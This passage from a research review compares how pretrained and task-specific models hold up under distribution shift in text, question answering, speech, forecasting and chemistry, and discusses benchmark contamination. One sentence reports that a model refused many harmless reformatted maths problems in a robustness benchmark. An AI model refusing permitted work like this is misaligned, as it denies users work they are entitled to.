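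The shifts came from pairing similar datasets or splitting one dataset by its metadata. In one pairing, models learned to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews using long IMDb reviews by members of the public, and were then tested on short remarks by critics from SST-2. The table gives accuracy in percent for this shift and its reverse. The LSTM and the convolutional network are older designs, and both use the same word vectors here.

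| Model | Trained on IMDb: IMDb | Trained on IMDb: SST-2 | Trained on SST-2: SST-2 | Trained on SST-2: IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 85.9 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| LSTM | 89.9 | 63.7 | 87.5 | 78.0 |
| Convolutional network | 91.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 81.0 |
| BERT Base | 91.8 | 87.6 | 91.9 | 87.5 |
| RoBERTa | 94.3 | 91.0 | 95.6 | 92.8 |

The best evidence for pretraining here is the comparison between BERT Base and the convolutional network after training on IMDb. Their in-distribution accuracies are within a point of each other, but BERT loses about 4 points on the critics' remarks and the convolutional network loses 8. But after training on SST-2, both lose 4.4 points, even though BERT's in-distribution accuracy is more than six points higher and losses usually shrink as accuracy rises.

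Results on the other datasets varied just as much. When models rated how similar two sentences are, an LSTM's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.76 to 0.38 between image captions and video captions, while RoBERTa's stayed at 0.94. The larger version of BERT fell from 0.88 to 0.64 when the shift was from news headlines to other news sentences. On Yelp reviews, where the shift was between American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants, RoBERTa's score fell by at most 2.2 points and that of the convolutional network in the table by at most 2.6, but the bag of words fell by up to 7.6 and a model that averaged word vectors by up to 9.9.

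Larger versions of BERT did not have smaller gaps. RoBERTa did better than BERT, and Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this partly to its larger and more diverse pretraining data. The amount of text can't be the full explanation, though, because one set of word vectors was trained on roughly 840 billion tokens, far more than BERT. Most of the "older" models used pretrained word vectors, so the study mainly compares pretraining a whole network with pretraining only its word vectors.

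The advantage may not extend to noisy data. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models and found that pretrained transformers were less robust to noise than traditional models.

### Question answering: old and new models on one line

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) used a more controlled shift in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They started from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), in which a model reads a Wikipedia passage and marks the words that answer a question. Answers are scored from 0 to 100 by F1, which measures the overlap between the marked words and a reference answer.

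Researchers repeated SQuAD's original procedure, with the same instructions to crowdworkers, on new Wikipedia passages, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They then tested more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard on the new questions. Scores on the new Wikipedia questions were within 1.5 points of the original scores on average, so collecting new questions did not by itself make a noticeable difference. The models lost an average of 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves and lost only 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points on those three sources, respectively, so the new passages were not simply much harder.

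| | SQuAD | Amazon reviews | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (an older model) | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 |
| Jenga (mid-table) | 82.8 | 64.1 | 18.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 |
| XLNet-123 (a later pretrained model) | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 |

BERT's gap is little more than half of BiDAF's, about what its higher SQuAD score would predict. Across all the models, the SQuAD score accounted for 94% of the variance in the Amazon score on the probit scale. Even a line drawn through just BiDAF and Jenga on that scale predicts Amazon scores of 81.0 for BERT-Large and 85.6 for XLNet-123, almost exactly what they scored. Pretraining gave both models much better answers on Amazon reviews but almost no effective robustness.

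Hendrycks and colleagues rejected the idea that pretrained models hold up better merely because they are more accurate. Their IMDb result supports that conclusion but the SQuAD results do not, so whether accuracy alone explains the robustness seems to depend on the shift. More varied labelled data can also help. Delphi, a model trained on six question-answering datasets, scored well above the line on Reddit and Amazon, although many other models with the same extra data did not.

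### Fine-tuning and prompting

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022), Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues compared over 350 pretrained models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. They used SQuAD as the in-distribution dataset and 15 others as out-of-distribution datasets, including questions about medical articles, film plots and school textbooks.

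The researchers fitted a baseline to the fully fine-tuned models. Effective robustness didn't vary much with architecture or size, and it wasn't much affected by two training methods designed to improve it or by fine-tuning only a small share of the weights. It depended more on how much the model learned from SQuAD. Models used zero-shot or with in-context learning were well above the baseline. The best in-context model did about as well on the OOD datasets as the best fine-tuned one, despite scoring more than 10 points lower on SQuAD. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-style models on 1,024 examples instead of 16, SQuAD scores rose and effective robustness fell.

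This closely resembles what happened when OpenAI adapted CLIP to ImageNet, and here too it is unclear what counts as in-distribution for a zero-shot model. Every model in the study was also pretrained, so comparing against the baseline does not isolate the effect of pretraining itself. On SearchQA, however, a set of quiz-show questions with web search results, most zero-shot and in-context models had no extra robustness.

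Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that earlier studies had mostly used shifts that were too easy. Their benchmark, BOSS, has five tasks, each with one ID dataset and three OOD datasets. The next table compares small models fine-tuned on the full ID dataset with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which received a few ID examples in its prompt. OOD scores are averages over each task's three OOD datasets.

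| Task | Fine-tuned, ID | Fine-tuned, OOD | GPT-3.5 Turbo, ID | GPT-3.5 Turbo, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews and posts | 90.9 | 57.5 | 87.8 | 72.5 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 89.4 | 45.5 | 68.1 | 49.5 |
| Finding names in text | 79.9 | 54.2 | 40.2 | 43.7 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 50.8 | 82.8 | 55.1 |

The fine-tuned models score higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo in every ID comparison but lower in three of the four OOD ones. The fifth task, toxic comment detection, follows the same pattern as most of the others. The gap between ID and OOD scores is a poor guide on its own, because in named entity recognition GPT-3.5 Turbo improves under shift but still scores 10 points lower than the fine-tuned model. Some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's OOD leads are narrow, and in natural language inference a larger fine-tuned model, T5-3B, beat it with an OOD average of 51.9.

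The dataset selection also favours GPT-3.5 Turbo, because Yuan and colleagues chose OOD datasets partly for how badly a fine-tuned model did on them. ImageNet-A has the same problem. BOSS also shows that a straight line isn't always the right baseline. On sentence inference, OOD scores first fell and then rose as ID scores improved, and on one set of deliberately altered toxic comments, models with better ID scores did worse.

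### What is out-of-distribution for a large language model?

A more basic problem with the GPT-3.5 figures is that the model may have trained on the OOD datasets in BOSS, which were public. Yuan and colleagues concede that it is unclear which datasets are OOD for a large language model, and write that the only confirmed shift is temporal.

For a fine-tuned BERT, "OOD" can mean "unlike the labelled data". A model that answers from an instruction alone has no labelled data for the task, so text can only be OOD relative to its pretraining data. Developers often don't disclose that data, and when they do, it may cover so much of the web that few ordinary kinds of text fall outside it. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that its two benchmark datasets are OOD for the models it tests. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) instead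 gives "OOD" an exact meaning, but only for a toy model trained from scratch on computer-written stories. Those stories should contain no typos, so typos should be new to the model.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, but still fail on familiar text when the goal or the rules of the interaction change.

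Contamination with test questions is easier to demonstrate than contamination with similar text. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new benchmarks quickly spread through code repositories, forums and derived datasets, which makes them hard to keep out of the next training run. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a direct check of four public base models, which have had only general pretraining. The researchers gave each model a few solved problems and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full, with its reference answer.

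Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a misspelling in the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first of the four models to last. This correction is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of those questions anyway. But a model may also have trained on questions that it doesn't reproduce, so a low count does not prove that the data were clean.

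### New text and altered problems

One way round this is to test models on text that didn't exist when they were trained. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, scored 80 base models on 7,000 samples of news, fiction, code, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles, collected for a July 2026 edition. They measured how well each model predicts the text by how far it could compress it:

compression rate = 100 × (−Σ log₂ p) / (8 × number of bytes),

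where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and the sum runs over the text. A 1,000-byte text takes up 8,000 bits uncompressed. If the model's predictions would let it be stored in 480 bits, the rate is 6%, and lower is better.

Google's Gemma-4-31B averaged 6.0%. Among the Qwen3.5 models, the rate improved from 8.6% with 0.8 billion parameters to 6.2% with 35 billion. Larger models therefore predict new text better, but these are absolute scores, and calculating a shift gap would also require matching scores on text from before each model's training cutoff. New text may also closely resemble or quote old text, and Tan and colleagues warn that a recent publication date doesn't by itself make a test clean.

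The other approach is to alter known problems, which can expose memorisation. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. With around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models did no better than the clean ones, which solved almost none of them. However, the largest model had only 344 million parameters. A much larger one might adapt a memorised solution to a reworded problem, so altering the problems could miss some of the contamination.

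MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo (2026), applies this idea to current coding agents. It alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, for instance by requiring lowercase filenames. DeepSWE is recent, and *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* had described its problems as unlikely to be in models' training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports reruns in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

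Both models kept more than four fifths of their original score, so most of their skill carried over. The losses are consistent with overfitting to the familiar tasks, but the changes may also have made some tasks harder. Scores from skilled programmers, or from a model known never to have trained on DeepSWE, would help separate these explanations, much as human scores did for SQuAD.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tried to hold difficulty constant by changing only how a problem is written. They took problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, and applied 13 transformations, such as reversing the words or interleaving two problems line by line. Each prompt explained how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely held up, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts. Five open-weight models did worse, with average accuracy drops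 of up to 54%. Some of these failures may reflect the limit on output length, since decoding a scrambled problem uses up some of that limit and the researchers counted unfinished answers as wrong. The transformations also leave the answer unchanged, so a model that decodes a problem it has memorised can still recall the solution, which makes the benchmark a better test of robustness to strange formats than of contamination.

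Distribution shift can be measured on a finer scale in chess. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), language models played decently in positions similar to those probably in their training data, but their play became unreliable in less similar positions. Reasoning before each move helped, but less so in unfamiliar positions. Those positions may also have been tactically harder, and the study could not fully separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity.

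### Applying this to other data

Later studies of text largely left out models without pretraining, because those models were no longer competitive. Gradient-boosted trees are still competitive on tables, so studies of tables can still compare a pretrained model with a strong task-specific one when both are trained on the same labelled rows and have similar ID accuracy. The comparison should not use OOD datasets that were picked because either model fails on them. Human scores, on tasks people can do, can help show how much of any loss comes from harder data, and so can a locally trained model like the one in the sepsis study.

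What counts as OOD is also clearer for networks pretrained only on synthetic tables than for language models that read tables.

If other data behave like SQuAD, a pretrained model's smaller shift gap will often reflect only its higher ID accuracy.

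## Speech, time series and molecules

The closest parallel to CLIP is Whisper, a speech-to-text transformer that OpenAI released in 2022. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of internet audio and the transcripts posted with it (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). About 438,000 of those hours were English speech with English transcripts. The researchers discarded transcripts that seemed to come from other speech recognisers, such as those entirely in capitals. They then tested Whisper zero-shot, on speech datasets whose training sets they had not used.

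The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript.

If a recogniser gets one word wrong and leaves one out of a 20-word sentence, its error rate is 10%.

The standard benchmark for speech recognition, LibriSpeech, has 960 hours of audiobook recordings. Recognisers trained on it reached an error rate of 1.4% on its "clean" test set, compared with a human error rate of 5.8% in an earlier study. But recognisers that matched a person's error rate on LibriSpeech made about twice as many errors as that person on other recordings.

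To measure robustness, Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0 that had the same error rate on LibriSpeech. Wav2vec 2.0 learns from audio without transcripts and then needs fine-tuning, in this case on LibriSpeech. The table gives word error rates in percent.

| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| LibriSpeech, harder speakers | 6.2 | 5.2 |
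| TED talks | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Telephone calls (Switchboard) | 28.3 | 13.8 |
| Volunteers reading sentences (Common Voice) | 29.9 | 9.0 |
| Interviews in African American English (CORAAL) | 35.6 | 16.2 |
| Dinner parties (CHiME-6) | 65.8 | 25.5 |
| Meetings, distant microphone (AMI) | 67.6 | 36.4 |
| Average of all 13 sets other than LibriSpeech clean | 29.3 | 12.8 |

The two models tie on LibriSpeech, but Whisper makes less than half as many errors on the other recordings, so the difference in effective robustness is clear without a fitted line. Whisper's smallest version, with 39 million parameters and a LibriSpeech error rate of 6.7%, did about as well on those recordings as the best LibriSpeech-trained model.

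The comparison also has the same weakness as CLIP's, since LibriSpeech is in-distribution for the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 but not for Whisper. Radford and colleagues similarly point out that people are tested on LibriSpeech without having trained on it.

The table also doesn't compare pretraining with no pretraining, because wav2vec 2.0 is pretrained too. The difference is that Whisper learned from transcribed speech in many settings, while wav2vec 2.0 had transcripts from only one.

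Two other features of the study could favour Whisper. Radford and colleagues wrote the program that standardises spelling and punctuation before scoring, and they warn that it may suit Whisper's style. They also removed overlapping transcripts from the training data only for the TED talks, so Whisper could have memorised transcripts from other test sets. Memorisation probably doesn't explain its lead, because its error on the TED talks is 62% lower than wav2vec 2.0's, compared with an average reduction of 55%.

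### Web audio and academic recordings

OpenAI did not release Whisper's training data, so Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoASR*, built an open equivalent from 3 million hours of web audio. Their models use Whisper's architecture and came close to Whisper's accuracy. They also made far fewer errors on five out-of-distribution datasets than 11 models trained on LibriSpeech, though they made more errors on LibriSpeech itself.

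To separate the effect of the audio's source from the effect of its amount, they used their own data to train the same network separately on web audio and on an equal number of hours from a mixture of academic collections. On CHiME-6 and CORAAL, which the academic mixture did not include, the web-trained models had lower error than the academic models and did better than the academic models' LibriSpeech scores would predict. Across all 14 sets of short recordings, the difference shrank to 0.2 points at the largest training size, but the academic mixture had an advantage there because it included training data from several of those sets.

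Adding more hours of the same mixture helps much less. When Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on random samples of their data, average English error fell from 30.5% with 3,405 hours to 10.9% with 54,486 hours. Training on the full collection, which is 12.5 times larger, lowered it by only one more point. Ngo and colleagues gained about two points by increasing their training data from 50,000 hours to a million. A random sample of 50,000 hours probably already includes most common accents, rooms and microphones.

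Cleaning the training data mattered more. Removing transcripts that had repeated lines or were mostly in capital letters cut the smallest OLMoASR model's error from 37.2% to 21.9%, although it discarded 43% of the audio.

Whisper makes fewer errors in languages that its training data covers better. Radford and colleagues estimated that its error in a language halves with every 16-fold increase in training data for that language. The amount of data accounted for 83% of the variance in error across languages on a logarithmic scale. Training on hundreds of thousands of hours of English did not make up for a shortage of Telugu or Hebrew data.

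### Recent tests with accents and noise

Speech recognisers trained on broad web data still make more errors in poor recording conditions. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested current models on British speakers using a financial voice assistant. Average error was 6.0% on clean audio, 12.9% over a simulated telephone line, 20.0% with overlapping speech and 28.6% with several disturbances at once. A fast version of Whisper had the largest drop in performance in any single condition, while a model from Alibaba's Qwen family was the most robust. Fine-tuning on telephone audio narrowed the gap for that kind of audio.

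Accent matters even without added noise. In *PAREDA* (2026), a collection of research discussions, Whisper's error rate was 18.2% for Australian speakers and 9.6% for Indian speakers. Playing the recordings at 1.5 times normal speed raised these rates to 26.0% and 14.8%, and adding white noise instead raised them to 22.5% and 14.7%. The groups contain different people, so accent may not fully explain the gap between them.

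The model that does best on clean audio can fall behind in noise. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared pipelines, in which Whisper transcribes speech and a language model answers from the text, with models that process the audio directly. When background chatter was as loud as the speaker, Google Gemini's score for judging the sentiment of film reviews fell from 90.4% to 80.2%. A Whisper pipeline that started two points lower lost 2.6 points. Both systems had extensive pretraining, so pretraining alone doesn't guarantee robustness to noise. The researchers attribute the pipeline's smaller drop to the varied audio Whisper was trained on.

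Whisper's robustness in transcription also may not carry over to other uses. In *Do Speech Representations Preserve Regional Accent Across Read and Spontaneous Speech?* (2026), classifiers used the internal features of several models to identify where a speaker came from. Whisper's features worked best when the training and test speech were in the same style, but accuracy fell markedly when one was read aloud and the other was spontaneous. Accuracy was more stable with features designed to recognise individual speakers. The linear probes on CLIP had a similar problem.

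These recent studies mostly compare large pretrained models with one another. They show how much accuracy such models still lose, but the evidence that pretrained models lose less than narrowly trained ones comes from the LibriSpeech comparisons.

### Forecasting a series without training on it

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a shop's daily sales. Forecasters have usually fitted a statistical model to each series or trained a network on a collection of related ones. A pretrained forecasting model instead takes the recent history of a new series and predicts the next values without changing its weights.

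Chronos, from Amazon, rescales the past values of a series, rounds each to one of a fixed set of levels, and predicts the next level the way a language model predicts the next word. Google's TimesFM divides the past values into short runs of consecutive values and predicts what follows. Salesforce trained Moirai to fill in hidden stretches of a series, and at test time the hidden stretch is the future.

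Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting, but it is narrower than zero-shot use of a language model. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) explains that the model is applied to new series but not to new kinds of problem. Zero-shot forecasting also resembles in-context learning, because the model infers how a series behaves from its history.

A model pretrained on other time series and applied to a new one is affected by two shifts, one from the pretraining series to the new series and one from the new series' past to its future. Only the second affects a model trained on the new series.

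### Benchmarks and overlapping data

Pretraining collections and benchmarks draw on the same public archives, so many scores reported as "zero-shot" come from models pretrained on some of the test datasets. According to *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026), Moirai's pretraining data included 76% of the datasets in that paper's evaluation, while TimesFM's included only two. To avoid this overlap, Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) released a benchmark of 23 datasets in *GIFT-Eval*, together with a pretraining collection that excludes them.

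Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, offer a broader comparison, with 100 tasks in areas such as energy, retail and health. The developers of each pretrained model must report which of the datasets it trained on. On those tasks, the benchmark replaces the model's score with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older model with no reported overlap. The benchmark measures point forecasts by the mean absolute scaled error:

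MASE = average forecast error / average seasonal change in the history.

The seasonal change is the difference between each value and the one a season earlier, for example the same weekday last week. The skill score then compares a model with the "seasonal naive" forecast, which simply repeats the last season:

skill = 1 − geometric mean over tasks of (model's error / seasonal naive error).

A skill of 30% means the model's error is typically 30% lower. The table also gives skill for probabilistic forecasts, which predict a range of outcomes.

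| Model | Type | Skill, point | Skill, probabilistic | Tasks with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 35.5% | 47.3% | 0% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 30.2% | 42.2% | 10% |
| TiRex | Pretrained | 30.0% | 42.6% | 1% |
| Moirai-2.0 | Pretrained | 27.2% | 39.3% | 28% |
| Chronos-Bolt | Pretrained | 26.5% | 38.9% | 0% |
| CatBoost | Trained on the task (boosted trees) | 23.7% | 23.0% | – |
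| Temporal Fusion Transformer | Trained on the task (neural network) | 20.5% | 32.2% | – |
| Statistical ensemble | Fitted to each series | 16.4% | 20.7% | – |

The pretrained models lead in both columns, though not always by much. For point forecasts, Chronos-2's error is about 15% lower than CatBoost's, but Chronos-Bolt's is only about 4% lower. For probabilistic forecasts, Chronos-2 beats the best locally trained model, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, by about 22%, and Chronos-Bolt beats it by about 10%. TabPFN-TS, an adaptation of the tabular model TabPFN, scored between Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2.

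The benchmark's ranking stayed the same when its designers left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped the ten tasks on which any other model had reported overlap. This check matters because several of the designers also built Chronos, and overlapping tasks receive a Chronos score, which might seem to favour their own models. A more serious limit is that developers report the overlap themselves. The benchmark also lacks ID scores for the pretrained models, so it shows that they forecast new series well, but not that they have smaller shift gaps or any effective robustness.

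How a pretrained model ranks also depends on the method it is compared with and the error measure. *Don't Learn the Shape* (2026) introduces FLAIR, a simple method that fits each series from its own history. On 25 datasets chosen to test Chronos zero-shot, FLAIR's error was 0.68 times that of the seasonal naive forecast on one measure, compared with 0.79 for Chronos-Bolt. On the other measure, Chronos-Bolt had the lower relative error, at 0.62 compared with 0.72 for FLAIR.

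### How much contamination helps

*How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) uses rain gauge data to measure the benefit of having trained on the test data. Chronos's training files include some gauges from a US national network but not others. The researchers compared 299 stretches of daily rainfall from 2010–2014 that they had matched to those files, value by value, with 300 stretches from the other gauges over the same years.

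Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges in its training files than on other gauges, apparently because their rainfall was harder to predict. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues concluded that any advantage from having seen a gauge was probably below 5.2% of the model's prediction loss, or 5.7% if nearby gauges are treated as related. Five models with no record of training on these gauges showed the same difference between the two groups.

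To see why the benefit was so small, the researchers added copies of rainfall records to the training data of six models and continued training. Five models needed 8 to 80 exposures to a record before they predicted it measurably better. Moirai, the sixth, showed no effect even after 320. In its original training, Chronos probably saw each day of these records only once or twice.

The bound covers one family of models and one kind of data, and other tests have found larger effects. When Aksu and colleagues retrained Moirai without their benchmark's training data, the original version scored better on most of the affected datasets. The rain-gauge comparison also doesn't measure any benefit from related data. The gauges outside the training files were typically 39 km from a gauge in those files, close enough to record many of the same storms. Chronos may therefore have learned a good deal about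 American rainfall that helps it with both groups, a benefit of coverage rather than memorisation.

### Forecasts made before the outcome

A stricter test collects forecasts before the outcomes exist. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) does this with activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It covers hourly to monthly counts of events, such as code updates and new followers, for 400 popular projects. In results up to 12 February 2026, the four pretrained models took the top four places.

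| Model | Average rank, point | Average rank, probabilistic |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| TiRex | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Moirai | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Chronos | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Best statistical or naive method | 5.4 | 5.8 |

The forecasts were poor in absolute terms. On the median series, TimesFM's point error was 0.61 times that of a model that always predicts zero, but its probabilistic error was 1.06 times that model's. Many of these counts are presumably zero or close to it, which makes always predicting zero hard to beat.

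*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results. It scored eight pretrained models and four classical methods on ten data streams, including weather, river levels and cryptocurrency prices, for a month in mid-2026. Most pretrained models ranked above the classical methods, but one of them, Toto, came last on one measure of point-forecast accuracy. TimesFM, which led on that measure, ranked below the classical method ARIMA on probabilistic forecasts.

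Wen and colleagues attribute the difference from older benchmarks to drift, meaning that the data change over time and some models handle this better. The evidence for this is weak. Chronos-2 and TimesFM ranked near the bottom for probabilistic forecasts over the month, yet each ranked first in at least one of four weekly snapshots. TimesFM also had by far the best probabilistic forecasts in the GitHub test. With only ten datasets and one month of data, the rankings may reflect which series happened to be hard for which model.

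The individual forecasts are more informative. When air pollution rose sharply, several pretrained models predicted the upward trend but underestimated the jump, while ARIMA's forecast stayed near past levels. When the flow of the Potomac River dropped quickly just after the forecasts began, the forecasts from every method shown lagged behind the drop. A river's past flow may not contain enough information to predict such a drop, even for a model trained on many other rivers.

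Extra variables can supply some of the missing information. On 42 fev-bench tasks that include time-varying data such as prices or weather, Chronos-2's probabilistic skill was 47.0% with those data and 40.9% without them. This six-point gain is larger than the differences between most of the leading models on the whole benchmark.

### Molecules with properties outside the training range

Chemists use models to search for molecules with unusual properties, so they need good predictions for values that the training data don't contain. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) tested such predictions for ten properties, including density, heat capacity and the energies of electrons. Eight come from QM9, a dataset of about 134,000 small molecules, and two from a set of about 10,000 molecules. The property values come from physical simulations.

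For each property, the researchers estimated how common each value is by centering a small bell curve on every molecule's value and adding the curves. They held out the molecules with the rarest values, mostly very high or very low ones, as the OOD test set. This was 10% of QM9 and 1,000 molecules from the smaller dataset. The ID test set was a random sample of the remaining molecules, and the models trained on the rest. For example, a model might train on molecules with middling heat capacities and then have to predict the highest and lowest.

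This is an extreme label shift, in which the training data contain almost no outcomes like those in the test set. The same physical laws determine a molecule's heat capacity in both sets, so there is no concept shift, and a perfect model of those laws would lose no accuracy on the test set.

None of the 15 models did well on every property. For the best one, GotenNet, OOD error was on average three times ID error. Based on the published errors, the ratio ranged from 1.2 for vibrational energy to 6.8 for the dipole moment, a measure of how unevenly charge is spread across a molecule.

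The next table compares seven of the models. The ID columns give R², the share of variance in the true values that the predictions account for. The OOD columns give the average R² within the high and low tails. The tails cover narrower ranges, so some decline from ID to OOD is expected. The electron energy gap is the difference between a molecule's highest occupied and lowest empty energy levels.

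| Model | Heat capacity, ID | Heat capacity, OOD | Electron energy gap, ID | Electron energy gap, OOD | Average OOD, ten properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GotenNet (uses 3D structure) | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.978 | 0.026 | 0.63 |
| ModernBERT (reads molecules as text) | 0.991 | 0.918 | 0.957 | 0.190 | 0.58 |
| Chemprop (uses atoms and bonds) | 0.990 | 0.463 | 0.980 | 0.078 | 0.37 |
| MoLFormer (chemical foundation model) | 0.995 | 0.453 | 0.978 | 0.097 | 0.24 |
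| ChemBERTa (chemical foundation model) | 0.985 | 0.126 | 0.944 | 0.076 | 0.17 |
| Regression Transformer (chemical foundation model) | 0.977 | 0.084 | 0.938 | 0.032 | 0.08 |
| Random forest | 0.988 | 0.011 | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0.06 |

The three chemical foundation models learned by predicting missing pieces in large collections of molecules written as strings of letters and symbols. They rank 12th, 13th and 14th of the 15 models by average OOD R², ahead of only the random forest, which averages training outcomes and so cannot predict values outside their range. On heat capacity, all seven models have similar ID scores, but their OOD scores differ widely.

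Plots of predicted against true values often form an S, because the predictions follow the true values through the middle of the range but flatten near its edges. A model with this pattern may still identify a molecule as unusual, which helps with choosing candidates to test, but it underestimates how unusual the molecule is.

### The same models with and without pretraining

In BOOM, Antoniuk and colleagues also fine-tuned the three foundation models with and without their pretraining, which is a more direct test than the ranking. Pretraining widened the shift gap for these models, because it lowered ID error by 31% for ChemBERTa, 35% for MoLFormer and 12% for Regression Transformer but made almost no difference to average OOD error. In the tails, it reduced R² by 39% for ChemBERTa and 53% for MoLFormer.

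Another experiment tested whether including the test molecules in pretraining helps. The researchers pretrained Chemprop on one property of every molecule in QM9, including the OOD test molecules, then fine-tuned it on a different property using only that property's training molecules. OOD error fell when the two properties were strongly correlated but rose when their correlation was below 0.35. Including the test molecules was therefore not enough, and the pretraining property also had to be relevant to the second property.

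Adding molecules with extreme property values to the training data improved Chemprop's OOD predictions for seven of the eight QM9 properties, even when those molecules made up only about 4% of the data. This is practical only for researchers who can obtain such molecules, which are usually what they are trying to find.

One smaller result favours pretraining. On laboratory measurements of how readily 4,200 compounds dissolve in fat rather than water, MoLFormer had the lowest OOD error of five models (0.96, compared with 1.05 for Chemprop), although Chemprop was slightly better in distribution. The five models did not include GotenNet or ModernBERT, so this doesn't show that MoLFormer would have beaten the strongest models.

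### Coverage and extrapolation

Pretraining may help when web data include the new conditions and fail when a task requires values beyond any in the training data. The speech results fit the first part well. Web audio includes telephone calls, accents and noisy rooms, and Whisper makes less than half as many errors on them as a model tuned to audiobooks.

Whisper and the chemical models also differ in what they learned from. Whisper was trained on noisy speech paired with the correct words. MoLFormer was pretrained on a great many molecules without their heat capacities, which it learned only from fine-tuning on molecules in the middle of the heat-capacity range. The closer equivalent in speech is wav2vec 2.0, which was pretrained on audio without transcripts, fine-tuned only on transcribed audiobooks, and did badly on other speech. In both cases, broad pretraining covered the inputs but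 not the relation between inputs and outcomes. BOOM's results for foundation models may therefore be due as much to missing labels as to the difficulty of extrapolation.

Most of BOOM's task-specific models also extrapolated badly, so the task itself is hard. But GotenNet predicted extreme heat capacities almost as well as ordinary ones. Heat capacity tends to grow with the number of atoms, and a network that adds up contributions from atoms can continue that pattern past the largest value in its training data. No model managed this for the electron energy gap, which follows no such simple rule. For molecules, a model's built-in assumptions mattered more than the breadth of its pretraining.

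Forecasting falls between speech and molecules. Pretrained models have learned many trends and seasonal patterns that usually carry over well to new series, but their advantage over boosted trees can be as small as 4%. They probably fail on sudden changes for a different reason than the models in BOOM fail on unfamiliar molecules. A molecule's structure largely determines its properties, but a river's future flow depends on more than its past flow, and neither wider coverage nor better extrapolation can make up for a variable missing from the data.

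Tables can pose all three problems, but extrapolation to new outcome values arises only when a model predicts a quantity, such as a price or the length of a hospital stay. When the outcome is yes or no, as with death in intensive care, the training data normally contain both answers, so the difficulty comes from unfamiliar inputs or a changed relation between inputs and outcome.

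## Hospital records: models pretrained on patient histories

The intensive-care models described earlier took one row of measurements per patient as input. A full electronic health record contains years of diagnoses, prescriptions, procedures and test results, each with a code and a date. Researchers have tested models pretrained on these histories across both years and hospitals. This data is much closer to ordinary tables than speech or photographs are.

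### From a record to a prediction

For example, CLMBR, a model developed at Stanford, treats each day of a patient's record as a set of codes from a fixed vocabulary, such as M32.9 for lupus. It also adds the broader categories of each diagnosis, so H61.23 (impacted earwax in both ears) comes with H61.2 and H61. This lets the model connect rare codes to common ones.

A network reads the days in order, together with the patient's age and the time since the previous entry, and condenses the history so far into a vector r. From this it predicts the codes of the next recorded day:

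p(code c on day i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−e_c · r_{i−1})),

where e_c is a vector that the network learns for code c. If e_c · r is −3, the predicted probability of that code is about 5%. Training raises the probabilities of the codes that did appear and lowers the others. Nobody has to label anything, because the next day's record contains the answers. Later versions predict one event at a time, as a language model predicts the next word.

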